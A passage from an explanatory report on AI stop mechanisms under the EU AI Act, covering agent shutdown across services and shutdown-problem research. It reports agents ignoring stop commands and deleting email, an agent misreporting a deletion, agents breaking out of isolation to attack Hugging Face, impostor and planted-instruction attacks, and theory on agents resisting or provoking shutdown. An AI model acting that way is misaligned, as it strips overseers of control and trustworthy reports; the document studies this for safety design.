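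The Article 79 procedure is much slower than an emergency stop. An authority can give a company up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall a non-compliant system, unless product law sets a shorter limit. The Article has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. Articles 20 and 26, like the stop rule, will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so authorities already have the procedure but can't yet fault a provider for leaving out a stop.

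### What the Act leaves undecided

Perez also complains that stop rules are vague about who must press the stop, on what evidence, and when the system may run again. The Act does not specify any event that requires the overseer to act, and no public authority can order the overseer to press the button. The deployer decides whether the trigger in Article 26 has been met, using the provider's instructions.

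The Act specifies who must inform whom, but it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. After a serious incident, for example, the deployer must tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. In Perez's view, this sets the order in which the parties hear about a problem but not the order in which they act.

Aviation law covers how to resume operation after a stop more fully than the AI Act does. US regulators lifted the 2019 grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in November 2020, after specifying the corrective work each aircraft needed before its next flight. The AI Act has no similar procedure for restarting a system that an overseer has stopped.

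Other AI laws do little better. Perez surveyed forty instruments and found seven with binding stop requirements. Of those seven, only the ones from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam provide for stopping an AI system in operation. The others mostly target a service or its use. The Korean and Vietnamese laws also give public authorities a role, which the EU's stop rule does not. In Korea, the head of a central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Vietnamese authorities can require a temporary suspension after a serious incident.

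The figure of seven in forty depends on what Perez counts. Thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots, and counting them as one would change the figure to seven in twenty-eight. Perez also excludes laws on existing activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes. The EU's rules on algorithmic trading require a kill function, but the survey would presumably exclude them for the same reason. The survey therefore shows a gap in AI-specific law, while some industries already have stop rules.

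### Can instructions and procedures fill the gap?

The Act may leave these details open for a good reason, since a recruiter and a waterworks operator need different rules. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to describe the oversight measures, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow those instructions. The European Commission's text of Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities when it puts the measures into practice. For recruitment software, the two companies could settle the open questions like this (the details are invented):

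| Question | Provider's instructions | Employer's procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Who may stop it? | Any assigned overseer, from the main screen | Every recruiter on duty, without a manager's approval |
| On what evidence? | An alert that one group's rejection rate is 1.5 times another's | The alert, or three similar complaints in a week |
| Who confirms the halt? | The screen shows whether scoring and outgoing emails have stopped | The recruiter checks both and records the time |
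| When may it restart? | After someone has found the cause and tested the repair | When a manager with no vacancy to fill approves it in writing |

This would answer most of Perez's questions within one organisation. It would also protect the recruiter, who could point to an agreed threshold if a manager complained about the delay.

But nothing in the Act clearly requires this much detail. The provider also has a commercial reason to set the threshold high, because customers who often stop a product may not renew it. A deployer can set a lower threshold for itself, but it may not know enough about the system to choose one sensibly. Its procedure also cannot bind other companies. If the provider hosts the software and a third company sends the emails, the employer needs contracts that oblige both to act. Instructions and procedures therefore work well for a system that one organisation controls,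 but much less well for an AI agent that acts through several companies' services.

### What does the provider have to put in writing?

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must draw up the technical documentation described in Annex IV of the Act. The documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs under Article 14, a description of how the provider validated and tested the system, and dated and signed test reports. The provider must also explain the oversight measures to the deployer in the instructions for use.

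Neither list names a stop. Perez points out that the only technical measure they name is help with interpreting the system's output. A provider could therefore write several pages on its explanation screen and one sentence on its stop. The assessment still has to cover the measures needed under Article 14, so an authority could object to that sentence, but the Act does not specify what a sufficient description contains.

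A useful description would give the safe states, the time the overseer has to react, the steps that lead to the halt, the longest time those steps took in tests, and what happens if one of them fails. Article 13 requires the instructions to list any necessary maintenance and how often to do it, and that list is a natural place to say how often the deployer should test the stop.

The deployer sees only part of this material. The provider must give an authority the technical documentation on reasoned request, but the deployer has no equivalent right. Perez proposes giving deployers access to the validation and testing procedures. This would help a hospital or a waterworks decide whether the provider's test conditions resemble its own. Providers would probably object that the procedures contain trade secrets, and Perez accepts that access would need confidentiality safeguards.

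### Why is oversight hard to test?

The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance with Article 14. An auditor can work through a checklist, or researchers can test whether real overseers notice problems and intervene. One sample checklist item is whether there is a stop button that lets the overseer intervene, and the escalator at Davis station would have passed an item like that.

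Experiments are more informative than checklists but expensive. They need people with expertise in psychology or user studies, and a result from one workplace may not apply to another. Langer and colleagues also find it unclear how often to repeat experiments, for example after a software update or a change of staff. They suggest combining the two methods, using an experiment when a checklist does not give a clear enough result.

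Some parts of Article 14 have no obvious correct answer to test against. Researchers define fairness in several ways that no system can satisfy all at once, so they may disagree about whether an overseer should have intervened. It is also hard to measure whether someone understands a system's limits. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best possible.

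The stop is easier to test than most of what Article 14 requires. A tester can press it, time the halt and check whether the system has reached its defined safe state. It is harder to test whether the overseer will use the stop when it is needed, because the provider has to stage a fault without warning the overseer and decide beforehand at what point a reasonable person should stop the system.

Testing whether overseers can stop the system in time also takes many trials. To be 95 per cent confident that they fail in fewer than 5 per cent of emergencies, a provider would need 59 independent trials without a failure. To show a failure rate below 1 per cent with the same confidence, it would need 299. A large provider could arrange this across many customers, but a small one probably couldn't. Smaller tests can still reveal serious problems. If four of ten recruiters never find the button,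 that is enough to show that the screen needs redesigning.

### What will the European standard cover?

A draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3:2026, may settle some of this. It is the third part of a planned framework on trustworthy AI. According to the British standards body BSI's page on the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*, it sets out terms, concepts, requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector. It is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, usually providers.

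The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is public, and several headings concern stopping:

- "Reaction timeframe" and "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" appear under risk management. They concern the same problem as the timing condition for a safe state, which a human overseer sometimes cannot meet.
- The draft has three categories of oversight measure, which are retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring.
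- A clause on what the overseer's controls must do has separate headings for "Disregard", "Override", "Reverse" and "Safe state transition". The first three repeat the verbs of Article 14(4)(d), and the last resembles the closing words of the stop rule.
- Measures that the provider leaves to the deployer have their own clause, with a heading on limits to the remaining risk.
- The final clause covers the instructions for use and the technical documentation.

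One heading covers testing for automation bias, but none mentions a stop button, restarting the system or testing the stop. The clauses may still cover these three subjects under other headings.

DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments in Germany until 7 October. No enquiry result appears to be public as of early December. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary shortcut for late AI standards. If the enquiry vote is positive, the European standards bodies can skip the formal vote and publish, holding any enquiry comments for the next version. If they use the shortcut here, a gap that someone pointed out in September could remain in the first edition.

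Outsiders have difficulty following the drafting of these standards because the draft costs at least €105.20 in Germany. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records that on 27 November the Ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent.

### How often should someone test the stop?

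A rarely used stop can break without anyone noticing. Suppose the stop at the waterworks in the earlier example switches the pumps from the AI to the timetable. If a relay sticks or a password expires, the AI will still run normally, so staff may not discover the fault until they press the stop and nothing happens.

Assume that such hidden faults occur on average once in ten years, which is a rate λ of 0.1 a year. Staff test the stop every T years and repair any fault they find. A fault is equally likely to appear at any time between two tests, so it stays hidden for half the interval on average. The average probability of failure on demand (PFD), meaning the chance that the stop fails when someone needs it, is then roughly:

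**PFD ≈ λ × T / 2**

With yearly tests, this gives 0.1 × 1 / 2 = 0.05, or 5 per cent. The approximation overstates the probability of failure for long intervals, so the table uses the exact formula, 1 − (1 − e<sup>−λT</sup>) / λT. The last column gives the probability just before a test, which is 1 − e<sup>−λT</sup>.

| Time between tests | Average chance of failure | Chance just before a test |
|---|---|---|
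| 1 month | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 3 months | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 1 year | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| 5 years | 21% | 39% |
| 10 years | 37% | 63% |

Testing this stop monthly instead of yearly makes it about twelve times less likely to fail when needed, without any change to its design. A provider that quotes a failure probability without a test interval has therefore given incomplete information. If the deployer skips tests, the stop becomes more likely to fail than the provider calculated.

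The test has to cover the whole stop. Suppose a monthly test checks only that the button sends its signal, which finds 80 per cent of hidden faults. The other 20 per cent, such as a stuck relay at the pumps, stay hidden until an overhaul that happens every ten years. The average chance that the stop fails when needed is then about 10 per cent, twice as high as with one complete test a year. A complete test means pressing the real button, checking that the AI no longer controls the pumps and confirming that the timetable keeps the pressure steady. If the waterworks already runs on its timetable for one quiet day a month to check the backup, an overseer can test both by using the stop button to start that day.

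The formula assumes that faults appear at random and at a constant rate. Software often breaks differently, because one update can disable the stop for every customer at once. The deployer should therefore test the stop after each update as well as on schedule. Attacks do not occur at a constant rate either. In 2017, malware later named Triton accidentally caused a shutdown at a Saudi petrochemical plant. It was designed to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state, and the plant's operators discovered it only because of the shutdown.

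The calculation also omits whether the overseer presses the stop in time. If the waterworks tests its stop yearly and its overseers press it in time in 70 per cent of emergencies, the system halts in about 67 per cent of them (0.952 × 0.70). Monthly tests would raise that only to 70 per cent. Training that got overseers to act in time in 85 per cent of emergencies would raise it to 81 per cent, even with yearly tests. The waterworks could check the stop and train its overseers together by starting some of its monthly tests with a simulated fault on the overseer's screen, without warning the overseer.

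## How is an AI agent stopped when it acts through many services?

An AI agent uses other software to carry out a multi-step task with little human involvement. It may read email, search websites, place orders and start other agents, often through several companies' services. Anyone who wants to stop it has to find all of that activity first.

### When does the stop rule cover an agent?

The Act does not single out agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes an agent as something that takes in information from its environment and acts on it, for example by calling a function in another program. An agent needs a stop only if it qualifies as high-risk by one of the two usual routes. An agent that books meeting rooms, for example, does not need one.

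Many agents consist of several AI systems working together. In its 2026 draft guidelines, the European Commission treats such a combination as a single AI system if its joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, and it applies this to agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. If one agent collects CVs, a second summarises them and a third ranks the applicants, the provider cannot classify only the third as high-risk. A preparatory part avoids the high-risk classification only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed results into the examination of individual cases. Having a human approve each step does not change the classification.

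The Commission wrote this for classification, not for Article 14. But if three agents count as one system when deciding whether the stop rule applies, it would be odd to treat them as separate systems when someone presses the button. A stop that halts the ranking agent while the collecting agent keeps emailing applicants would probably not satisfy Article 14.

The draft's treatment of general-purpose systems, described earlier, also affects agents. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), calls this "a very significant expansion" that could reach chatbots and agents. If a provider excludes high-risk uses and a customer sets up the agent to rank applicants anyway, the customer can take on the provider's obligations under Article 25. The customer would then have to give its overseers a working way to stop software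 that other companies wrote and host.

### The model and the program around it

An agent has at least two parts. A language model receives text and produces text, including requests, such as a search for emails older than a week. The model cannot search or delete emails by itself, so an ordinary program, often called the orchestrator, carries out each request and sends the result back to the model, which produces the next request.

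A typed "stop" reaches the model as more input text, which competes with the original task instructions. The model will usually end the task in response, but this isn't guaranteed. If the orchestrator doesn't carry out the model's requests, they have no effect, whatever the model produces.

An incident in February 2026 shows the difference. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and control through chat. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved, but it began deleting them. Simon Willison reproduces her post and describes her screenshot (Willison, 2026). Between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept going. She ran to the computer and, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety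 director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, ended every process on it.

Yue says her inbox was too large for the model's working memory, so the program condensed the conversation and lost her instruction to wait. This account comes from her own posts and screenshot, which the press has repeated, including Ahmed (2026) in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*. Windows Central reports that hundreds of emails were deleted, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. At least one command in the screenshot was meant to move mail to the trash, from which people can often recover it.

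OpenClaw's program did have a stop function. According to the code change in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the documented triggers had been the command "/stop" and six single words, including "stop" and "abort". None of Yue's three messages matched, so the program presumably passed them to the model as ordinary text. The single word "stop" might have worked. A release a day or so after her post added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as triggers and made the program ignore punctuation at the end of a message (OpenClaw, 2026).

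OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists twenty English phrases, including all three of Yue's, but the list is still a guess at what frightened people will type. "Stop deleting my emails" is not on it, so by default the model receives that message only at the next break between its steps. A button avoids this problem because every press means the same thing.

A model's announcement that it has stopped is also unreliable. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make OpenClaw agents misbehave in a live test environment. One agent, called Ash, announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it answered again whenever someone new addressed it. Ash could not halt its own processing, and the program kept sending it messages.

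### How many agents have a documented stop?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as it stood at the end of 2025. It found a way to pause or stop the agent in 20 of them. Four others act autonomously but had no documented stop: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, which both operate a web browser, were also difficult to interrupt in the middle of a task.

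Some business platforms offered only a choice between stopping every agent and withdrawing the whole deployment. An overseer who has to halt forty working agents to stop a faulty one will probably hesitate. The same problem arises when several sessions share one process. A proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, a common interface between agents and the programs people use to run them, would add a command to cancel one session's work and free its memory. Without such a command, freeing the memory requires ending the whole process, along with everyone else's sessions.

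Staufer and colleagues did not test any of the stops, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. The figure of 20 therefore counts documented stops. OpenClaw's stop was also documented, but it did not help Yue. Some of the other ten agents may have an undocumented stop, and any of the products may have changed in the year since.

### Where can someone halt an agent?

The orchestrator is one of five places where someone can halt an agent. Each stop leaves something running if nobody uses the others.

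| Place | Who usually controls it | What can continue if this is the only stop |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | The model company or the holder of the paid account | Scheduled scripts that need no model, or the agent itself on another model |
| Orchestrator | The deployer or the company that hosts the agent | Background commands, and agents that run elsewhere |
| Credentials (passwords and access tokens) | The deployer and the services that issued them | Work that needs no login, and sessions that are still open |
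| Tool connections | The deployer or the agent platform | The same action through a different tool, such as a web browser |
| Outside services | Their own operators | Everything the agent does elsewhere |

Cutting off an agent's model may not stop the agent, because many agents can use more than one. OpenClaw, for example, lets users set a chain of fallback models and tries the next one when a model is unavailable. If an overseer blocks the first model, the agent may switch to the second.

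The **orchestrator** is usually the best place to start, provided that its stop also reaches the sub-agents it has started. By default, OpenClaw allows five active sub-agents per session and five levels of them (*Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*). If every level were full, one agent would have 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 others below it. Typing "/stop" in the main chat cancels all of them and reports how many stopped and how many did not. But an ordinary abort call from another program leaves the sub-agents working if it does not name a particular run. Commands that an agent deliberately started in the background also continue after that agent stops. OpenClaw tells users to end those commands by asking the agent to run a kill command, so stopping them depends on the model again.

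Ending the process, as Yue did, may not be final either. Since OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026), some interrupted tasks resume after a restart, and sub-agents are supposed to check whether an uncertain action went through before they continue. This is useful after a power cut, but after an emergency an overseer wants the tasks to stay stopped. OpenClaw does treat an explicit stop of a sub-agent as final, so an overseer can get a latching stop by using the command, whereas ending the process may stop the work only until the restart.

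Withdrawing the agent's credentials works even if the orchestrator has crashed or someone else runs it. Some services keep existing sessions open after a password change, so the overseer may also have to end those sessions. Blocking a tool connection is more selective and can, for example, let the agent keep reading prices but prevent it from ordering anything.

An **outside service** can refuse an agent's requests without anyone else's cooperation. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment, and about 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A service can protect only itself this way, and it first has to recognise the traffic. Only 7 of the 30 agents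 in the index publish stable details that websites can use to identify them, and 6 present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically.

Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain a working stop at every site where someone could halt an agent, and emergency powers to order a halt at the level of the computing infrastructure. This is sensible because control is so divided, but five separate stops help only if someone knows what each one halts. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that a provider's basic task is a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. An overseer needs the same inventory to know whether a stop has missed anything.

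### Stopping a purchasing agent

Suppose a hotel group uses an agent to buy supplies. (All details are invented.) At 11:00 an overseer notices that the agent has been confusing single items with packs of ten and ordering far too much. At that moment:

- The main agent is planning next week's purchases.
- One sub-agent is emailing suppliers for quotes.
- Another is filling in a €9,000 order for linen on a supplier's website.
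- A scheduled script, which does not use the model, will reorder €3,000 of cleaning products at 6:00 the next morning.
- An order for €24,000 of mattresses went out at 10:40. The supplier accepts cancellations until 14:00.

An agent that buys linen is not high-risk, because Annex III does not list that use. It might be high-risk if the group also used it to assess and select freelance cleaners, since Hogan Lovells notes that the Commission's draft applies the employment rules to freelancers too.

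The table shows what the group still spends on faulty orders by the next morning if the overseer uses only one stop. These amounts hold if the sub-agents keep running when the main agent stops, the agent has no second model, and the hotel's only login with the mattress supplier belongs to the agent.

| Stop | Linen | Cleaning products | Mattresses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the main agent | €9,000 | €3,000 | €24,000 | €36,000 |
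| Cut off the model | €0 | €3,000 | €24,000 | €27,000 |
| Withdraw the agent's logins | €0 | €0 | €24,000 | €24,000 |

Withdrawing the logins is the best of these, but it locks the staff out too. They can then save the €24,000 only by reaching the supplier some other way before 14:00. A better stop would take these steps in order:

1. Block all outgoing orders, payments and emails at the tool connections. The linen order then fails whatever the model produces.
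2. Set the "stopped" marker described earlier for both the orchestrator and the scheduler. It has to cover incoming messages as well, because a supplier's reply at 11:30 could otherwise set off a new run.
3. Halt the main agent, then the sub-agents. In the reverse order, the main agent might replace each sub-agent that disappears.
4. Check the suppliers' own records for open orders, and have an employee cancel the mattresses from a separate login.
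5. Withdraw the agent's logins and end its open sessions.
6. Save the logs, give each unfinished purchase to a named employee, and tell the hotels to order urgent supplies by hand.

One button can trigger the first three steps within seconds. After that, nothing new can go out, but the state is safe only until 14:00, the deadline for cancelling the mattresses. The last three steps need people, so the provider should show that deadline on the overseer's screen.

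The fourth step relies on the suppliers' records because an agent's account of its own actions can be wrong. In one experiment by Shapira and colleagues, the agent Ash reported that it had deleted a confidential email. It had reset its own mail program instead, and its owner found the message still in the mailbox on the mail company's website.

Each of the agent's actions needs a different remedy. Staff can empty the linen basket. They can cancel the mattresses through a compensating transaction of the kind described earlier. They can't unsend the requests for quotes, so they have to write to the suppliers again. If the agent has saved a note in its memory that towels come singly, it will repeat the mistake after a restart, so staff should correct the note or restore a copy of the memory from before the error.

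### Who may give the stop command?

As noted earlier, letting anyone stop online software, as on a factory floor, would invite sabotage.

In a similar test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher who was not the owner of the agent Ash changed their display name on the chat service Discord to "Chris", the owner's name. In the channel where the two had already been talking, Ash checked the account's permanent user number and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange, and Ash accepted the name. The researchers write in their summary that Ash complied with a system shutdown, but in a caption they write that it only began to prepare one. Ash did delete its memory and configuration files at the impostor's request, and the impostor was able to reassign administrative access.

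Two other researchers manipulated Ash without impersonating anyone. One got it to stop answering other users by reproaching it for a real breach of privacy, which the owner reversed with one message. The other got it to try to shut down other agents by planting instructions in a document it consulted. These are single cases with an early version of one product, chosen to expose weaknesses, so they don't show how often such attacks succeed.

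They do show that a stop command for an agent needs authentication, and that the orchestrator should check it. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user number into the agent's instructions. That would have defeated this impostor, but the model would still have to apply the rule each time, and a long conversation might push the rule out of the model's context, as happened to Yue's instruction. A program that compares the sender's number with a stored list gives the same answer every time.

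Machine builders can let anyone press the stop button because only people near the machine can reach it. A saboteur has to enter the factory, colleagues can see who pressed the button, and each button stops only one machine. Even so, Perez notes that an unwarranted stop on an escalator can injure riders. An online agent has none of the factory's limits, so an attacker could repeatedly stop it from another continent.

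But authentication can also keep out the right person. An overseer who has forgotten a password, or whose phone has no signal, is in much the same position as Yue. The check should therefore happen before the emergency. The overseer can sign in at the start of a shift, after which stopping the agent takes one press. The permissions can also differ according to how much harm a false command would do:

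| Command | Who may give it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Hold outgoing orders for 30 minutes | Any employee, or a supplier that has received a strange order | Work account or order number |
| Stop the agent | Overseers and their deputies | Device signed in beforehand |
| Restart it, delete its memory or change its owner | A named manager | Fresh login and a second person's approval |

The first row keeps most of the factory principle. A supplier that receives an order for 4,000 towels may be the first to notice the fault, and a false alarm delays the purchase by half an hour. To prevent abuse, each order number should allow only one hold. The first row would be a bad idea for an agent that is dangerous to interrupt, such as one that controls water pressure. The Act requires the stop only for assigned overseers, so a provider may leave out the first row.

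The impostor had the files deleted and the access reassigned, which did more lasting damage than a shutdown alone would have. A stop command should therefore only stop the agent, and anything irreversible should require the stricter check. If the sign-in service fails when someone needs to stop the agent, the expiring permission described earlier would still halt the orders.

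## What if the system has reasons to avoid being stopped?

The stops discussed so far can fail without any action by the AI, because a relay sticks, an overseer hesitates or nobody knows about a sub-agent. A capable agent might also cause a stop to fail, because it can't finish its task if it is stopped halfway.

Researchers call this the shutdown problem. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) defines it as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last condition makes the problem hard, because an agent that never does anything meets the first two.

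Many systems don't have this problem. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has no information about its off switch and no way to interfere with it, so its goals don't affect whether people can turn it off. They would if it had both the information and a way to interfere.

In this literature, an agent "prefers" one outcome to another if it would reliably choose the first. The word describes behaviour and does not imply that the agent fears being switched off.

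### Why most goals favour staying on

An agent can usually achieve more of its goal if it keeps running, whatever the goal is. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if ...". An agent can therefore have a reason to avoid being stopped if it has a task and understands enough to see that a stop would interrupt it, even if it has no survival instinct.

An obvious remedy is to reward the agent for accepting shutdown. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examines an agent that receives one score for ordinary work if nobody presses the button and another for shutting down if somebody does. The agent shuts down after a press, but the size of the shutdown score affects what it does beforehand.

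Suppose an agent gets 10 points for ordinary work, and there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will press the stop button. The agent could lose 1 point to block the button, or misbehave so badly that someone is certain to press it. If it leaves the button alone, its expected reward is 0.7 × 10 points plus 0.3 times the reward for shutting down.

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block it | Provoke a press | Best for the agent |
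|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.6 | 9 | 2 | Block it |
| 8 | 9.4 | 9 | 8 | Leave it alone |
| 15 | 11.5 | 9 | 15 | Provoke a press |

Rewards between about 6.7 and 10 work in this example only because the penalty for blocking the button is fairly large. If the penalty were 0.1 points instead of 1, the reward would have to lie between about 9.7 and 10. The right reward also changes whenever the agent's prospects change, so a designer cannot set it just once.

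Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier proposed a method called utility indifference, which keeps adjusting the reward so that the agent expects the same score whether or not the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues prove that their version of such an agent will not give up any reward to block or cause a press in the way the table shows. They also find two new faults.

The agent has no reason to keep the stop button working in anything it builds. In one example, it writes software for heavy machinery on a construction site. If making the machines obey the stop button takes even slightly more effort, the agent leaves that feature out, because the adjusted reward makes up for any loss after the button is pressed.

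The other fault is that the adjustment can lead an agent to cause its own shutdown when its luck is bad. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 on average. It could build a small arm that presses the agent's stop button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, when the agent scores 10, so the adjustment raises the reward for a press to 10 as well. The agent can now expect 10 points whichever way the coin lands, so it builds the arm.

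*Human Control* (2023) also concludes that utility indifference removes the agent's incentive to control the shutdown instruction but does not fully ensure corrigibility, the broader property of accepting correction. The paper distinguishes the agent's decision to obey from whether the agent and its subagents have actually shut down. Overseers need to make the same distinction for agents that act through many services.

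Soares and colleagues argue that penalizing an agent for deceiving people or blocking the button does not solve the problem either. An agent that still gains from deception has a reason to look for methods that the penalty's definition does not cover. They compare such penalties to a cooling element added to a toaster that burns bread.

The paper also leaves open what counts as a safe state. If an agent is putting up a building when the stop arrives, dropping control of its machinery at once could endanger people nearby. But if it has to take down what it has built, parts of it must keep running for hours or days. The paper presents the button as a simplified model for studying correction that was not expected to be installed in a real agent, though nine years later the EU required a real one.

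### An agent that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts with a robot that aims to do what a person wants but does not know exactly what that is. The robot has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan at once and bypass the person, propose the plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets the plan go ahead or switches the robot off.

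Let *U* be the plan's value to the person, and let switching off be worth 0. A person who always chooses correctly allows the plan only when *U* is positive. The robot compares:

- **Acting:** the average of *U*
- **Switching itself off:** 0
- **Waiting:** the average of *U* with every negative value replaced by 0

Waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the plan is good or bad.

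Suppose the robot estimates that its plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person vetoes the plan if it is bad. The robot gains 4.8 by leaving its off switch alone.

Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth:

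**6 × (1 − e) − 4.8 × e = 6 − 10.8e**

This exceeds 1.2 as long as *e* is below 4.8 / 10.8, or about 44 per cent. The robot should therefore accept supervision from someone who is wrong fairly often. But that tolerance shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident in its plan:

| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect person | Error rate above which waiting no longer pays |
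|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 | 6 | 44% |
| 90% | 7.8 | 9 | 12% |
| 99% | 9.78 | 9.9 | 1.2% |

The robot should bypass a person who errs only once in fifty decisions if it is 99 per cent confident. Sometimes that is sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But a confident robot may be wrong about its plan, and that is when its designers most need the switch. They can't simply make the robot more uncertain, because a robot that knows too little about what people want isn't much use.

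The game also assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only from their decision about the switch. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. Soares and colleagues had raised a related worry that an agent uncertain about its goals might still resist being stopped. For example, an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure which drugs work best, yet resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

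Later papers relax some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the robot private information and shows that more information can make it defer either more or less.

Even if all this worked, it would fit the stop rule imperfectly. Article 14(4)(e) gives the overseer the power to stop a high-risk system regardless of how often the overseer is right. A recruiter who errs in 15 per cent of cases has that power, but the robot in the second row of the table would do better by bypassing the recruiter.

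### Can an agent learn to avoid interruptions?

An agent may also learn to avoid being stopped without reasoning about its off switch. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, and an interruption usually reduces its reward.

Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for taking a short corridor and 7 for taking a long one. Half the time, an overseer sees people in the short corridor and turns the robot back, so it earns nothing. If the robot values each corridor by the average points it earned there, it values the short one at 5 and learns to take the long one, where the overseer does not interrupt it.

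In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong asked which learning algorithms avoid this effect, a property they called safe interruptibility. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) summarises their answer for interruptions that override the agent's action:

- **Q-learning** is safely interruptible. It values a position by the best action available there, whatever action the agent actually took. The robot in the example still values the short corridor at 10 points.
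- **Sarsa** is not, because it learns from the actions actually taken, including those that the overseer imposed.
- **Policy-gradient methods**, which directly adjust how likely the agent is to take each action, are not either. A simple modification sometimes fixes Sarsa and these methods.

According to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the result for Q-learning holds only if the agent keeps exploring and overseers do not interrupt it every time while it is still learning, although the probability that an interruption takes effect may rise towards 1.

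Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses policy-gradient methods, so current AI agents do not get this protection automatically. The result also covers only how interruptions affect learning, so it does not rule out an agent that already understands its off switch and plans around it.

If a provider trains a purchasing agent on records of its own work and scores it by completed orders, every press of the stop button counts as a failure. The training may then favour behaviour that makes overseers press the button less often, including hiding problems from them. The provider can leave interrupted runs out of the score or give them a neutral score, and then check whether the agent behaves differently when a stop is likely.

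### What Thornley's theorems show

Thornley's theorems cover a wider class of agents than the model by Soares and colleagues. The first considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. It assumes that:

- the agent thinks at least one step ahead;
- its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C;
- its preference between two options does not depend on which others are available;
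- it prefers a higher chance of a better outcome;
- shifting probability between outcomes it ranks equally makes no difference to it;
- it does not mind manipulating the button as such.

An agent like this will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome without a press, and to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one.

The second theorem suggests that useful agents will usually have one of these preferences. It adds an assumption called completeness, which means that if the agent has no preference between two outcomes, they are exactly tied, and the slightest improvement to either makes the agent prefer it. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It may have a short or a long life and find between zero and five facts in either, which gives 36 pairs of one short and one long life. If the agent always prefers more facts when comparing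 lives of the same length, at most 6 of those pairs can be ties. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence the button.

The third theorem concerns how much an agent will give up to prevent its shutdown, which increases with the agent's patience. Manipulating a button takes time and effort, which might deter the agent, but a useful agent has to be patient enough to accept a loss now for a larger gain later. If it would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, it would also give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101.

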